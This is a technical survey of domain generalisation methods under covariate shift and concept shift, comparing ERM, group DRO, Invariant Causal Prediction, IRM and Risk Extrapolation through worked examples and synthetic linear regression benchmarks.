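# Benchmarks for invariant prediction and domain generalisation under covariate shift

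## Covariate shift, invariance and the methods under test

Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning that develops predictors for data unlike their training data. In ordinary supervised learning, a learner fits a function from inputs $X$ to a target $Y$ and is tested on examples from the same probability distribution. In domain generalisation, by contrast, the learner gets several labelled datasets, each from its own setting, and has to predict well in settings that none of them covers. To compare methods, researchers build benchmarks, many of them synthetic, in which they control exactly how the data change between training and test.

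Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and target stays the same. This can make a model's predictions much worse, even though it seems the mildest kind of distribution shift. It is also an awkward case for the field's best-known methods, which search for a relation with the target that holds in every dataset. Under covariate shift, the whole input already has such a relation.

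### Environments and the ways they differ

In the stock example, most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A neural network can do well in training by labelling green landscapes as cows, and then fail on a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to argue against the habit of shuffling all available data together, which loses the information about which correlations vary with the source of the data.

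Keep the sources apart and each one becomes an *environment* (or *domain*): a group of examples that share one joint distribution $P_e(X,Y)$. The *risk* of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there,

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong a prediction is. The joint distribution factors into $P_e(X)\,P_e(Y\mid X)$, so two things can move between environments. In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays fixed. In *concept shift*, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.

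Whether the cow photographs exhibit covariate shift or a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ depends on how much the rest of the picture, apart from the background, reveals about the label. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 80% of photographs from one country and 90% from another. If every photograph shows the animal clearly, its shape determines the label regardless of the background. $P(Y\mid X)$ is then the same in both countries, and the difference between them is pure covariate shift.

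If the photographs are blurred so that the visible shape matches the true animal only 80% of the time, independently of the background, then the background carries information that the shape lacks. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a cow-like shape on sand is a cow is 0.50 in the country where backgrounds match 80% of the time, 0.31 where they match 90% of the time, and 0.97 in a third country where they match only 10% of the time. This difference between countries is concept shift, even though the cows themselves are the same.

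In all these cases, the probability of a cow given a cow-like shape alone is 0.80. Shape is an *invariant feature*, a part of the input whose relation to the target is the same in every environment. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the target in training but not reliably elsewhere. An *invariant predictor* uses a representation $\Phi(X)$, some function of the input, for which $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$ is the same in every environment. An older line of work instead seeks a representation whose own distribution $P_e(\Phi(X))$ is the same in every environment. Matching those distributions goes wrong when, for example, one country has more cows than another.

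In causal modelling, a structural equation model expresses each variable as a function of its direct causes plus noise. An intervention replaces one or more of those equations, as when a photographer moves every cow to a beach. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) defines *interventional shift* as a change in $P(X,Y)$ that results from interventions on the inputs while the mechanism that produces $Y$ stays fixed. It may involve covariate shift, concept shift or both. Intervening on a cause of the target typically changes only $P(X)$, while intervening on an *anti-causal* feature, an input that is an effect of the target, usually changes $P(Y\mid X)$ as well.

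### What covariate shift costs a small model

Go back to the clear photographs, where $P(Y\mid X)$ never changes, and take a network of limited *capacity*, meaning that the range of functions it can represent is too narrow to get everything right. It mislabels 5% of animals on grass, the common background, and 40% of animals on sand, the rare one. With nine photographs in ten on grass, its risk is

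$$0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.40=0.085.$$

Reverse the mix and the same network has risk

$$0.1\times0.05+0.9\times0.40=0.365,$$

more than four times as high. The network's error rate was highest where training examples were few, which was cheap in training and expensive afterwards. A network that labelled both backgrounds perfectly would not notice the reversal at all.

Suppose a network of the same size could instead have reached an error of 0.15 on both backgrounds. This "even" network has a higher error than the "lopsided" one in training but a much lower error after the reversal. The numbers are invented, but they show which network would score better under each training objective. Suppose also that there are two training environments of equal size, one with a 90/10 mix of grass and sand and the other with an 80/20 mix.

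| Network | Risk at 90/10 (training) | Risk at 80/20 (training) | Risk at 70/30 | Risk at 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided (0.05 on grass, 0.40 on sand) | 0.085 | 0.120 | 0.155 | 0.365 |
| Even (0.15 on both) | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

### Pooling and worst cases: ERM and group DRO

*Empirical Risk Minimisation* (ERM) is the default. It pools the examples and minimises their average loss. With $m$ training environments, $n_e$ examples in environment $e$ and $n$ examples in total,

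$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\frac{n_e}{n}\,R_e(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the predictor and $R_e$ is now the average loss on the sample. ERM has no penalty, and it rewards accuracy in proportion to how often each kind of example occurs. It picks the lopsided network, whose average risk of 0.1025 beats 0.15.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst training environment:

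$$\min_\theta\ \max_{e}\,R_e(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda_e\ge0,\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_e R_e(\theta).$$

The weights $\lambda_e$ describe a mixture of the training environments. The two sides are equal because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, so group DRO protects against every such mixture but not against other shifts. In the table, it still selects the lopsided network because 0.120 is less than 0.150.

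Much depends on how the researcher defines the groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) make one group for every combination of label and spurious attribute. Cows on sand would then form a separate group, which would directly show the lopsided network's weakness. This approach requires knowing the spurious attribute in advance and recording it for every training example.

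Group DRO has a more basic limitation under concept shift. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In the blurred photographs, the background helps prediction in both the 80% and the 90% country, so it helps under any weighting of the two, and group DRO still uses it.

### Invariant Causal Prediction

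The idea of looking for what stays constant across environments comes from statistics. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the fact that, in a causal model, the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes stays the same under interventions on any variable other than $Y$. This constancy usually breaks if one of the causes is left out or an effect of $Y$ is included. Their method, Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), uses constancy as a test for causes.

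For every subset $S$ of the input variables, ICP tests the hypothesis that one regression fits all environments:

$$H_{0,S}:\quad Y^e = X^e\gamma+\varepsilon^e,\qquad \varepsilon^e\ \text{independent of}\ X^e_S,\qquad \varepsilon^e\sim F\ \text{for all}\ e.$$

The coefficient vector $\gamma$ is zero outside $S$, and both $\gamma$ and the noise distribution $F$ must be common to every environment. In the quicker of the two versions that Peters and colleagues propose, the analyst fits one linear regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals (the prediction errors) have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest. ICP then returns the variables common to all the subsets that pass:

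$$\hat S=\bigcap_{S:\,H_{0,S}\ \text{not rejected}}S .$$

The set of true causes $S^*$ satisfies the hypothesis, so a test at level $\alpha$ accepts it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Whenever the test accepts $S^*$, the intersection $\hat S$ of the accepted sets is a subset of $S^*$. This gives the guarantee $P(\hat S\subseteq S^*)\ge 1-\alpha$.

This guarantee makes ICP conservative. With a single environment, the empty set passes the test, so the intersection is empty and ICP identifies no causes. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) reports an application of ICP to 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of unaltered yeast and 1,479 of strains that each lacked one gene. ICP found eight significant cause-and-effect pairs in the whole genome, six of which were true strong effects.

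The same review explains that causes matter for prediction because, in a linear model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case squared error over all environments that leave the mechanism of $Y$ unchanged, however much they change the inputs. ICP is unsuitable for a benchmark on photographs, however. It needs input variables that could meaningfully be causes, and single pixels could not. The number of subsets it has to test doubles with every added variable. It also requires the residuals to have the same distribution in every environment, so it rejects even the true causes if the target is noisier in one environment than in another.

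### IRM and IRMv1

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) keeps the principle and drops the tests. It splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it, and requires that the same $w$ be the best possible one in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for all } e.$$

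Here $w\circ\Phi$ applies $\Phi$ first and then $w$, and $\bar w$ ranges over the alternative classifiers. For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in regression and classification, the constraint reduces to requiring that the expected target $\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]$ be the same across environments for every value $h$ that occurs in all of them. Because only these averages must match, an environment can be noisier than the others without violating the constraint, which removes one of ICP's weaknesses.

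The constraint contains a separate optimisation for every environment, which makes it impractical for a deep network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a substitute, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

In this version $\Phi$ is the entire predictor and $w$ is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how fast the risk in environment $e$ changes as the predictions are scaled up or down. When it is zero in every environment, rescaling the predictions would not lower the risk in any of them. The weight $\lambda\ge0$ sets how much the gradient penalty counts relative to accuracy.

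In a small example, the penalty favours the feature whose correlation with the label is the same in both countries. If cows and grass are coded as $+1$ and camels and sand as $-1$, predicting $c$ times the background under squared error gives a gradient of $2(c^2-c\,\rho_e)$. Here $\rho_e$ is the correlation between background and label, which is 0.6 in the 80% country and 0.8 in the 90% country. The gradient is therefore zero at $c=0.6$ in the first country and at $c=0.8$ in the second. Setting $c=0.7$ leaves gradients of $+0.14$ and $-0.14$. The blurred shape has correlation 0.6 with the label in both countries, so predicting 0.6 times the shape gives a zero gradient in both. Between these two predictors, ERM selects the background, which has a summed risk of 1.02 against 1.28 for the shape. IRMv1 selects the shape once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7.

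Setting $c=0$ also makes the penalty vanish, and only the risk term rules that out. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a predictor that is not invariant can sometimes avoid the penalty because it covers only linear classifiers. The penalty is also non-convex, which makes the result sensitive to where training starts.

### Risk Extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues replace equality of classifiers with something easier to measure, equality of risks. Their Risk Extrapolation (REx) comes in two forms. Minimax REx (MM-REx) is group DRO with negative weights allowed:

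$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}\lambda_eR_e(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\Big[(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)\Big].$$

The number $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest weight an environment may receive. When it is zero, the formula is group DRO. When it is negative, every environment except the worst gets a negative weight, so the objective rewards higher risk in those environments. As $\lambda_{\min}$ falls towards minus infinity, the objective forces all the risks to be equal.

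The table shows why MM-REx allows negative weights. With two environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, the 80/20 environment gets weight 2 and the 90/10 environment gets weight $-1$, which gives a 70/30 mix found in neither environment. The lopsided network scores 0.155 on this mix and the even network scores 0.150, so MM-REx selects the even one. At $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ the extrapolated mix is 10/90. Below $-8$ the share of grass becomes negative, and the combination no longer corresponds to any possible set of photographs.

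V-REx, which Krueger and colleagues found simpler, more stable and more effective, penalises the variance of the risks directly:

$$\min_\theta\ \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big)+\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta).$$

At $\beta=0$, V-REx is equivalent to ERM if the environments are equally large. In the worked example, the even network has a lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds roughly 310. This threshold is large only because the two training mixes are so similar.

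Requiring equal risks is a much weaker condition than requiring equal residual distributions, as ICP does. Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can still identify causes in a linear structural equation model, provided that the environments include three interventions on each input, each fixing it at a different constant. If a coefficient is wrong, at most two intervention values can give the same squared error, because those values solve a quadratic equation, so a third intervention reveals the error. The proof assumes that the target is equally noisy in every environment. Without that assumption, equalising risks can conflict with predicting correctly.

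### Invariance under pure covariate shift

Suppose now that only $P(X)$ differs between environments. Write $r(a,x)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,Y)\mid X=x]$ for the expected loss of answering $a$ on input $x$. Under covariate shift this function is the same in every environment, and

$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_e}\big[r(f(x),x)\big].$$

Let $f^*$ be the predictor that gives the best answer at each $x$. No choice of $P_e(X)$ can make another predictor better, so $f^*$ minimises the risk in every environment. It therefore minimises both the pooled risk (ERM) and the worst-environment risk (group DRO). It also satisfies IRM's constraint, with the identity representation $\Phi(x)=x$ and $w=f^*$, and no other pair has lower risk. The constraint therefore does not exclude any ERM optimum. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) treats covariate shift as this special case, and finds that ERM and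 IRM both approach the ideal solution as data accumulate and need similar sample sizes.

Krueger and colleagues draw the same conclusion but overstate it when they write that any predictor is then an invariant predictor. In the clear photographs, a network that uses only the background is still not invariant, because the probability of a cow given grass is 0.8 in one country and 0.9 in the other. Invariance can still distinguish a good representation from a bad one, but it doesn't help a learner that has already found $f^*$.

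REx is the exception among these methods, which is sometimes a disadvantage. Suppose the photographs on sand are so hazy that even $f^*$ mislabels 30% of them, against 2% on grass. Its risks are then 0.048 at 90/10 and 0.076 at 80/20. Nothing can improve the predictions on sand, so the only way to equalise the risks is to make the predictions on grass worse. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish underfitting, which can be corrected, from irreducible noise.

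With unlimited data and capacity, a covariate-shift benchmark could not rank ERM above or below IRM, so any differences between methods must come from the ways real training falls short of that ideal. A similar effect may explain why plain pooled ERM has been so hard to beat on the standard vision benchmarks. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue that it has been hard to beat because a single function of the image is optimal in every domain of those benchmarks.

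Limited capacity is the clearest of these. Given the two networks in the table and the raw photograph as its representation, IRM would choose the lopsided network, because it performs better in both training environments. REx would choose the other. Krueger and colleagues give an example in which a model must guess whether an input is "costly" or "cheap" with no information about it. Missing a costly input incurs a loss of 4, and a false alarm incurs a loss of 2. If costly inputs make up 50% of one training environment and 70% of the other, ERM and group DRO both answer "costly" every time. Their risks are 1.0 and 0.6 in the two environments, but would rise to 2 if costly inputs disappeared. REx answers "cheap" a third of the time, so its risk is higher in both training environments but stays at 1.33 whatever the mix.

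With too little data, many predictors reach zero training error, and the learning algorithm determines which one is chosen. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a case with half as many training examples as input variables. The target equals a million times a combination of its causes, and the inputs also include effects of the target that are larger still. Because the target is an exact function of its causes, $P(Y\mid X)$ is fixed and only the input distribution shifts. But predicting from the causes takes very large weights and predicting from the effects takes very small ones. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards small weights, so it tends to favour the effects. An invariance penalty could therefore help even without concept shift.

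Missing support means that some inputs never occur in training. If no training photograph shows sand, the data provide no information about $P(Y\mid X)$ for photographs that do. IRM's constraint does not supply this information, since it compares environments only at values of $\Phi$ that they share. Any success on sand must come from an added assumption, such as that a linear classifier continues to hold outside the range of the data.

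The path of optimisation also matters, and researchers have measured its effect. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The bird is visible in every picture, so this is close to pure covariate shift. Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the target and gender as the spurious attribute.

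| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To convergence, standard settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The figures are test accuracies, in per cent, for the group with the lowest accuracy. Under standard settings both methods fit the training images almost perfectly, so both objectives are close to their minimum and do little to favour one solution over another. The methods tie on CelebA, but the gap on Waterbirds is harder to explain. Krueger and colleagues cite it as evidence that the input mix matters even for high-capacity models, while Sagawa and colleagues themselves describe the two methods as performing similarly in this regime. When a strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit, ERM sacrifices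 accuracy on the rare group, whereas group DRO does not. The objectives are the same in all three rows, but the rows differ in how far training went towards satisfying them.

### Why the benchmarks are synthetic

With natural photographs, researchers can rarely tell which of these causes is at work, because they do not know the best achievable accuracy in each environment or whether $P(Y\mid X)$ changed when the camera moved. A researcher who writes the equations that generate the data knows both. In a linear model, comparing the learned weights with the true ones reveals whether a predictor relies on a spurious input, even when its test error is low. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, and the test environment reverses this relationship. The best accuracy achievable without colour is known exactly for this dataset.

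The designer can also vary one factor at a time: the mix of inputs with the labelling rule held fixed, the strength of a spurious correlation with the mix held fixed, or the noise alone. This matters because a method's gain under a combined shift is weak evidence of which part of the shift it handled. The weakness of the approach is that the designer also decides which feature is spurious and how the environments differ, so a method can outperform others because its assumptions happen to match those choices.

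## Linear regression from causes and effects

The simplest of these synthetic benchmarks has three variables and three linear equations. Arjovsky and colleagues use it first as a worked example for IRM and then, in a larger version, as a test. One input is a cause of the target and the other is an effect of it:

$$X_1\leftarrow N_1,\qquad Y\leftarrow X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2\leftarrow Y+N_2 .$$

The three noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. In the basic version, $N_1$ and $N_Y$ both have variance $s$, which differs between environments, while $N_2$ has variance 1 in every environment. As a medical example, let $X_1$ be the dose of a pathogen that a patient inhaled, $Y$ the severity of the infection and $X_2$ a thermometer reading. The environments are hospitals, and the task is to predict severity from the dose and the thermometer reading.

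### Weights that move and weights that stay

With normal variables of mean zero, the prediction with the lowest squared error is a weighted sum of the inputs. Subtracting $X_1$ from $X_2$ leaves $N_Y+N_2$. The first of these terms is exactly the part of the target that the cause does not explain, and it accounts for a share $s/(s+1)$ of the variance of the sum. The best guess of $N_Y$ is therefore that share of $X_2-X_1$. Adding $X_1$ back gives

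$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=X_1+\frac{s}{s+1}(X_2-X_1)=\frac{1}{s+1}\,X_1+\frac{s}{s+1}\,X_2 .$$

The regression on both variables has weights of 0.091 on the cause and 0.909 on the effect at $s=10$, and 0.048 and 0.952 at $s=20$. A regression on the effect alone has weight $2s/(2s+1)$, which also changes with $s$. Only the regression on the cause alone has the same weight, 1, for every $s$, so the causal weights are $(1,0)$. Always predicting zero is just as stable but has little predictive value.

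Every variance and covariance that enters the regression is linear in $s$, so pooling two environments of equal size gives the same weights as one environment with the average $s$. With training environments at $s=10$ and $s=20$, ERM puts a weight of 1/16 on the cause and 15/16 on the effect. Group DRO fits the environment with the higher loss, $s=20$, so its weight on the effect is slightly larger, at 0.952.

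The expected squared errors are awkward for the invariant rule.

| Rule | $s=0.1$ | $s=10$ (training) | $s=20$ (training) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, $\hat Y=X_1$ | 0.10 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| ERM, $\hat Y=0.0625X_1+0.9375X_2$ | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

As long as only $s$ changes, the ERM rule's error exceeds the causal rule's by at most 0.88, and it is far lower wherever the target is noisy. ERM also has the lower worst-case error over any range of $s$ that includes the training values. The argument for the causal rule depends on interventions on the effect, $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues include an environment where $X_2$ is fixed at a million. The ERM rule then has a squared error of about $9\times10^{11}$, while the causal rule's error is unchanged. Under interventions of unlimited size, the causal rule, $(1,0)$, is the only linear rule whose worst-case error stays finite.

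### Which changes are covariate shift

The basic version changes two things at once, because $s$ sets both the spread of the cause and the noise in the target. Give the three noise terms separate variances $v_1$, $v_Y$ and $v_2$, and the same derivation yields

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_1,X_2]=\frac{v_2}{v_Y+v_2}X_1+\frac{v_Y}{v_Y+v_2}X_2,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_1,X_2)=\frac{v_Yv_2}{v_Y+v_2}.$$

The variance of the cause, $v_1$, appears in neither expression, so changing it alone is pure covariate shift. Changing either of the other two variances alters $P(Y\mid X)$, and also $P(X)$ because both noise terms contribute to $X_2$.

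| What changes | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X_1)$ | $P(Y\mid X_1,X_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread or mean of the cause | changes | fixed | fixed |
| Noise in the target, $v_Y$ | changes | mean fixed, spread changes | changes |
| Noise in the effect, $v_2$ | changes | fixed | changes |

Suppose that $v_Y=v_2=1$ and only $v_1$ differs between hospitals. The best rule is then half the dose plus half the thermometer reading. Its squared error is 0.5 in every hospital, compared with 1 for the causal rule. ERM, group DRO and IRM all select this rule, as they do under any pure covariate shift, and REx also selects it here because the risks are equal. All four methods therefore rely on the thermometer and fail if thermometers break in a later hospital.

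Invariant Causal Prediction, by contrast, selects only the cause, which is the intersection of the sets that pass its test. The set containing both inputs and the set containing only the cause pass. The set containing only the effect fails because $P(Y\mid X_2)$ depends on $v_1$, and the empty set fails because the variance of $Y$ changes. So a pure change in $P(X)$ can be enough to identify a cause, even though it doesn't lead a method that minimises prediction error to favour that cause.

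*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) has a variant that separates covariate shift from concept shift more cleanly. The cause has mean $\mu$ and variance 1, the target's noise has a fixed variance of 1, and the effect is $\beta Y$ plus noise of variance 1. The training environments are $(\mu,\beta)=(1,10)$ and $(2,20)$. The regression on both inputs has weights $1/(\beta^2+1)$ and $\beta/(\beta^2+1)$. Changing $\mu$ shifts $P(X_1)$ but doesn't affect these weights, so the concept shift comes entirely from $\beta$. Because the target is equally noisy everywhere, the causal rule has a risk of exactly 1 in both environments, and a method that equalises risks can keep it.

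The variant also shows why a representation with a stable distribution is a poor substitute for one with a stable relation to the target. The combination $X_2-30X_1$ is normal with mean $-20$ and variance 501 in both training environments, so it passes a distribution-matching test, but its covariance with the target is $-10$ in the first environment and $+10$ in the second. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* argues that, once the mean of the cause varies, matching distributions forces the representation to be constant. In these two environments the method can do worse than that, because this non-constant combination also satisfies the matching condition.

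### Unequal noise and the two penalties

In the basic version with training environments at $s=0.1$ and $s=1.5$, the causal rule $\hat Y=X_1$ has an error equal to the target's own noise, so its risks are 0.1 and 1.5. The rule is still correct in the second environment, but the target there is harder to predict from its cause. V-REx still penalises the rule by $0.49\beta$, because the variance of the two risks is $0.7^2=0.49$.

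For a rule that puts weight $b$ on the effect and $1-b$ on the cause, the risk in an environment is $(1-b)^2s+b^2$. Only the first term depends on the environment, so the risks are equal across environments only when $b=1$ and the rule predicts from the effect alone. Minimising the V-REx objective for increasing values of $\beta$ gives the following path.

| Rule | Weight on the effect | Risk at $s=0.1$ | Risk at $s=1.5$ |
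|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| ERM ($\beta=0$) | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| V-REx, $\beta=10$ | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| V-REx, $\beta=100$ | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| V-REx, limit of large $\beta$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no penalty, V-REx gives the ERM solution, which is already half wrong. Strengthening the penalty moves it further from the causal rule. Tuning $\beta$ cannot help, because the best value for recovering the causal weights is zero.

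Krueger and colleagues derive the general result. For weights $a$ on the cause and $b$ on the effect, with all true coefficients equal to 1, the risk is

$$R_e=(a+b-1)^2\,v_1+(b-1)^2\,v_Y+b^2\,v_2 .$$

If only the effect's noise $v_2$ varies, equal risks require $b=0$, and minimising the remaining risk gives $a=1$, the causal rule. If only the target's noise $v_Y$ varies, equal risks require $b=1$, and minimising the remaining risk gives $a=0$, the opposite rule. These conclusions still hold if the spread of the cause varies in step with either noise, because the variances' coefficients in the risk are squares, and their sum is zero only if each one is zero.

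IRMv1 handles the same two environments correctly. Half of its gradient, for weights $a$ and $b$ in the basic version, is

$$s\big[(a+b)(a+b-1)+b(b-1)\big]+b^2 .$$

For this to be zero at two different values of $s$, both $b^2$ and the bracket must be zero. That leaves $b=0$ with $a=1$ or $a=0$, which are the causal rule and the rule that always predicts zero. Of these two, the causal rule has the lower summed risk, 1.6 against 3.2. Its penalty, at $(1,0)$, does not depend on the target's noise. The ERM rule has an even lower summed risk, 0.89, but its penalty is not zero, so the causal rule has the lower total objective once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.

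Arjovsky and colleagues also use this model to explain why IRMv1 penalises a gradient rather than the distance between each environment's best regression weights, which might seem more natural. Suppose the representation shrinks the effect by a factor $c$. If $c$ is not zero, least squares undoes the shrinking by giving the effect a weight of $s/((s+1)c)$, which is 91 at $s=10$ and $c=0.01$. At $c=0$, the correct answer, the effect drops out of the regression. The distance therefore grows without bound as $c$ approaches zero but vanishes at $c=0$, which would give gradient descent no usable path. The gradient penalty is smooth at $c=0$.

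The disagreement between IRM and REx is thus about whether a target's noise level is part of its mechanism. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise level to vary, because it does so in real problems without changing the best prediction from the causes. Krueger and colleagues require the whole of $P(Y\mid X_1)$ to stay fixed, and they do not consider a ban on interventions on $Y$ overly restrictive. Requiring this would be a strong assumption for the hospitals, since patients with the same dose could easily vary more in one hospital than in another.

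### The eight settings

The full benchmark gives the cause and the effect ten dimensions each. An environment is a number $e$, the standard deviation of the noise in the cause and of one other noise term. Each experiment draws 1,000 samples from three training environments, with $e=0.2$, 2 and 5. Three yes-or-no choices produce the eight settings:

- In the fully observed settings (F), there is no confounder. In the partially observed ones (P), a hidden ten-dimensional variable influences the cause, the target and the effect.
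- Either the effect's noise has standard deviation $e$ and the target's noise is fixed (O), or the target's noise has standard deviation $e$ and the effect's is fixed (E).
- The learner sees the inputs as they are (U) or scrambled (S), meaning after a rotation that mixes causes and effects in every observed coordinate.

The letter O stands for homoskedastic (constant noise) and E for heteroskedastic (varying noise). Arjovsky and colleagues define the letters the other way round in their paper. Krueger and colleagues use the definitions given here, and their results make sense only with those definitions, because REx succeeds in the O settings and fails in the E settings.

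All eight settings change $P(Y\mid X)$ as well as the cause's spread, so neither option is a covariate-shift benchmark. A change in the cause's spread alone would be harmless. With true weights of one and no confounder, the best weight on the effect rises from 0.04 to 0.80 to 0.96 across the three environments when the target's noise varies, and falls from 0.96 to 0.20 to 0.04 when the effect's noise varies.

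Arjovsky and colleagues score the estimated weights rather than the predictions, after undoing any rotation. They measure the average squared error on the causal weights and the size of the weights on the effects, which should be zero. They compare ERM, ICP and IRMv1, choosing IRMv1's $\lambda$ by its performance in the environment with $e=5$. IRMv1 estimates both the causal and non-causal weights most accurately in all eight settings, and in most of them its errors are orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

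How much this matters for prediction depends on which noise varies. If all three environments are pooled, the formula above gives ERM a weight on the effect of 0.91 when the target's noise varies, but only 0.09 when the effect's noise varies. When the effect's noise varies, ERM's squared error per dimension is 0.82, 0.86 and 1.04 in the three environments, while the causal rule's is 1 in all of them. A method can therefore reduce the error in that weight a hundredfold and gain almost no accuracy, or even lose some, unless it is tested in an environment where the effect is much noisier than in training. At $e=10$, the ERM rule's error would be 1.70.

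ICP has large errors on the weights of the causes and small errors on those of the effects. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to ICP being conservative. It rejects most inputs as causes, and a method that rejected every input would have no error on the effects. Several of the settings also break ICP's assumptions. The target's noise varies in half of the settings, and after scrambling, no subset of the observed coordinates contains only causes. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* adds that because ICP tests residuals, even a mildly wrong model leaves it without a useful predictor.

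IRM succeeds here with fewer environments than its theory assumes. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear models that covers scrambled inputs, but it requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, roughly the number of directions it keeps. With twenty inputs and ten causal directions, the theorem requires more than twelve environments, and the benchmark has three. Two environments were enough in the one-dimensional version because the quadratic conditions happened to have only two common solutions.

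The theorem also assumes that the target's noise is independent of its causes, which a hidden confounder violates when it acts on both. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization*, which starts from the same linear model for its comparison of four named shifts, considers a confounder that acts on the target's noise and on the effect. That type leaves the regression on the cause intact. If the confounder $H$ also feeds into the cause, with strength $h$, and into the target, with strength $k$, then the regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ has slope

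$$1+\frac{hk\,\mathrm{Var}(H)}{h^2\,\mathrm{Var}(H)+\mathrm{Var}(N_1)} .$$

In the benchmark, both variances equal $e^2$ and cancel, so the slope is $1+hk/(h^2+1)$ in every environment. This slope is invariant but not causal, and matching regressions across environments cannot remove such a bias. The partially observed settings are mild tests only if the confounder is weak.

### REx on the same tasks

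Krueger and colleagues ran IRM and REx on all eight settings with seven trials each. To try to correct for unequal noise, they also ran a version of REx that takes the target's variance in each environment as a baseline and subtracts it from that environment's risk. The table gives mean squared errors between the true and estimated weights.

| Setting | Weights on | IRM | REx | REx with baseline |
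|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect's noise varies, no confounder (FOU) | causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| | effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Effect's noise varies, confounder (POU) | causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| | effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| Target's noise varies, no confounder (FEU) | causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| | effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |
| Target's noise varies, confounder (PEU) | causes | 0.010 | 0.078 | 1.060 |
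| | effects | 0.099 | 46.724 | 0.995 |

With fixed noise in the target, REx and IRM both come close to the true weights, and a hidden confounder makes little difference to either. When the target's noise varies, IRM's error on the effects rises to about 0.1, while REx's rises to 19 and 47. The algebra explains why REx's error would rise, but not why it rises this much. If the true weights are one, switching entirely to predicting from the effects would give an error of about 1 on the weights for both causes and effects. REx instead has nearly correct weights on the causes and very large ones on the effects, which looks more like a failure of optimisation as well as a misdirected objective. Krueger and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

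The baseline worsens results in the settings where plain REx works, because it removes more than the noise. The variance of the target is $v_1+v_Y$, where $v_1$ is the variance of the cause and only $v_Y$ is noise. Subtracting the full variance from the causal rule's risk leaves $-v_1$, which also varies between environments. A baseline equal to $v_Y$ would work, but computing it requires already knowing the causal rule.

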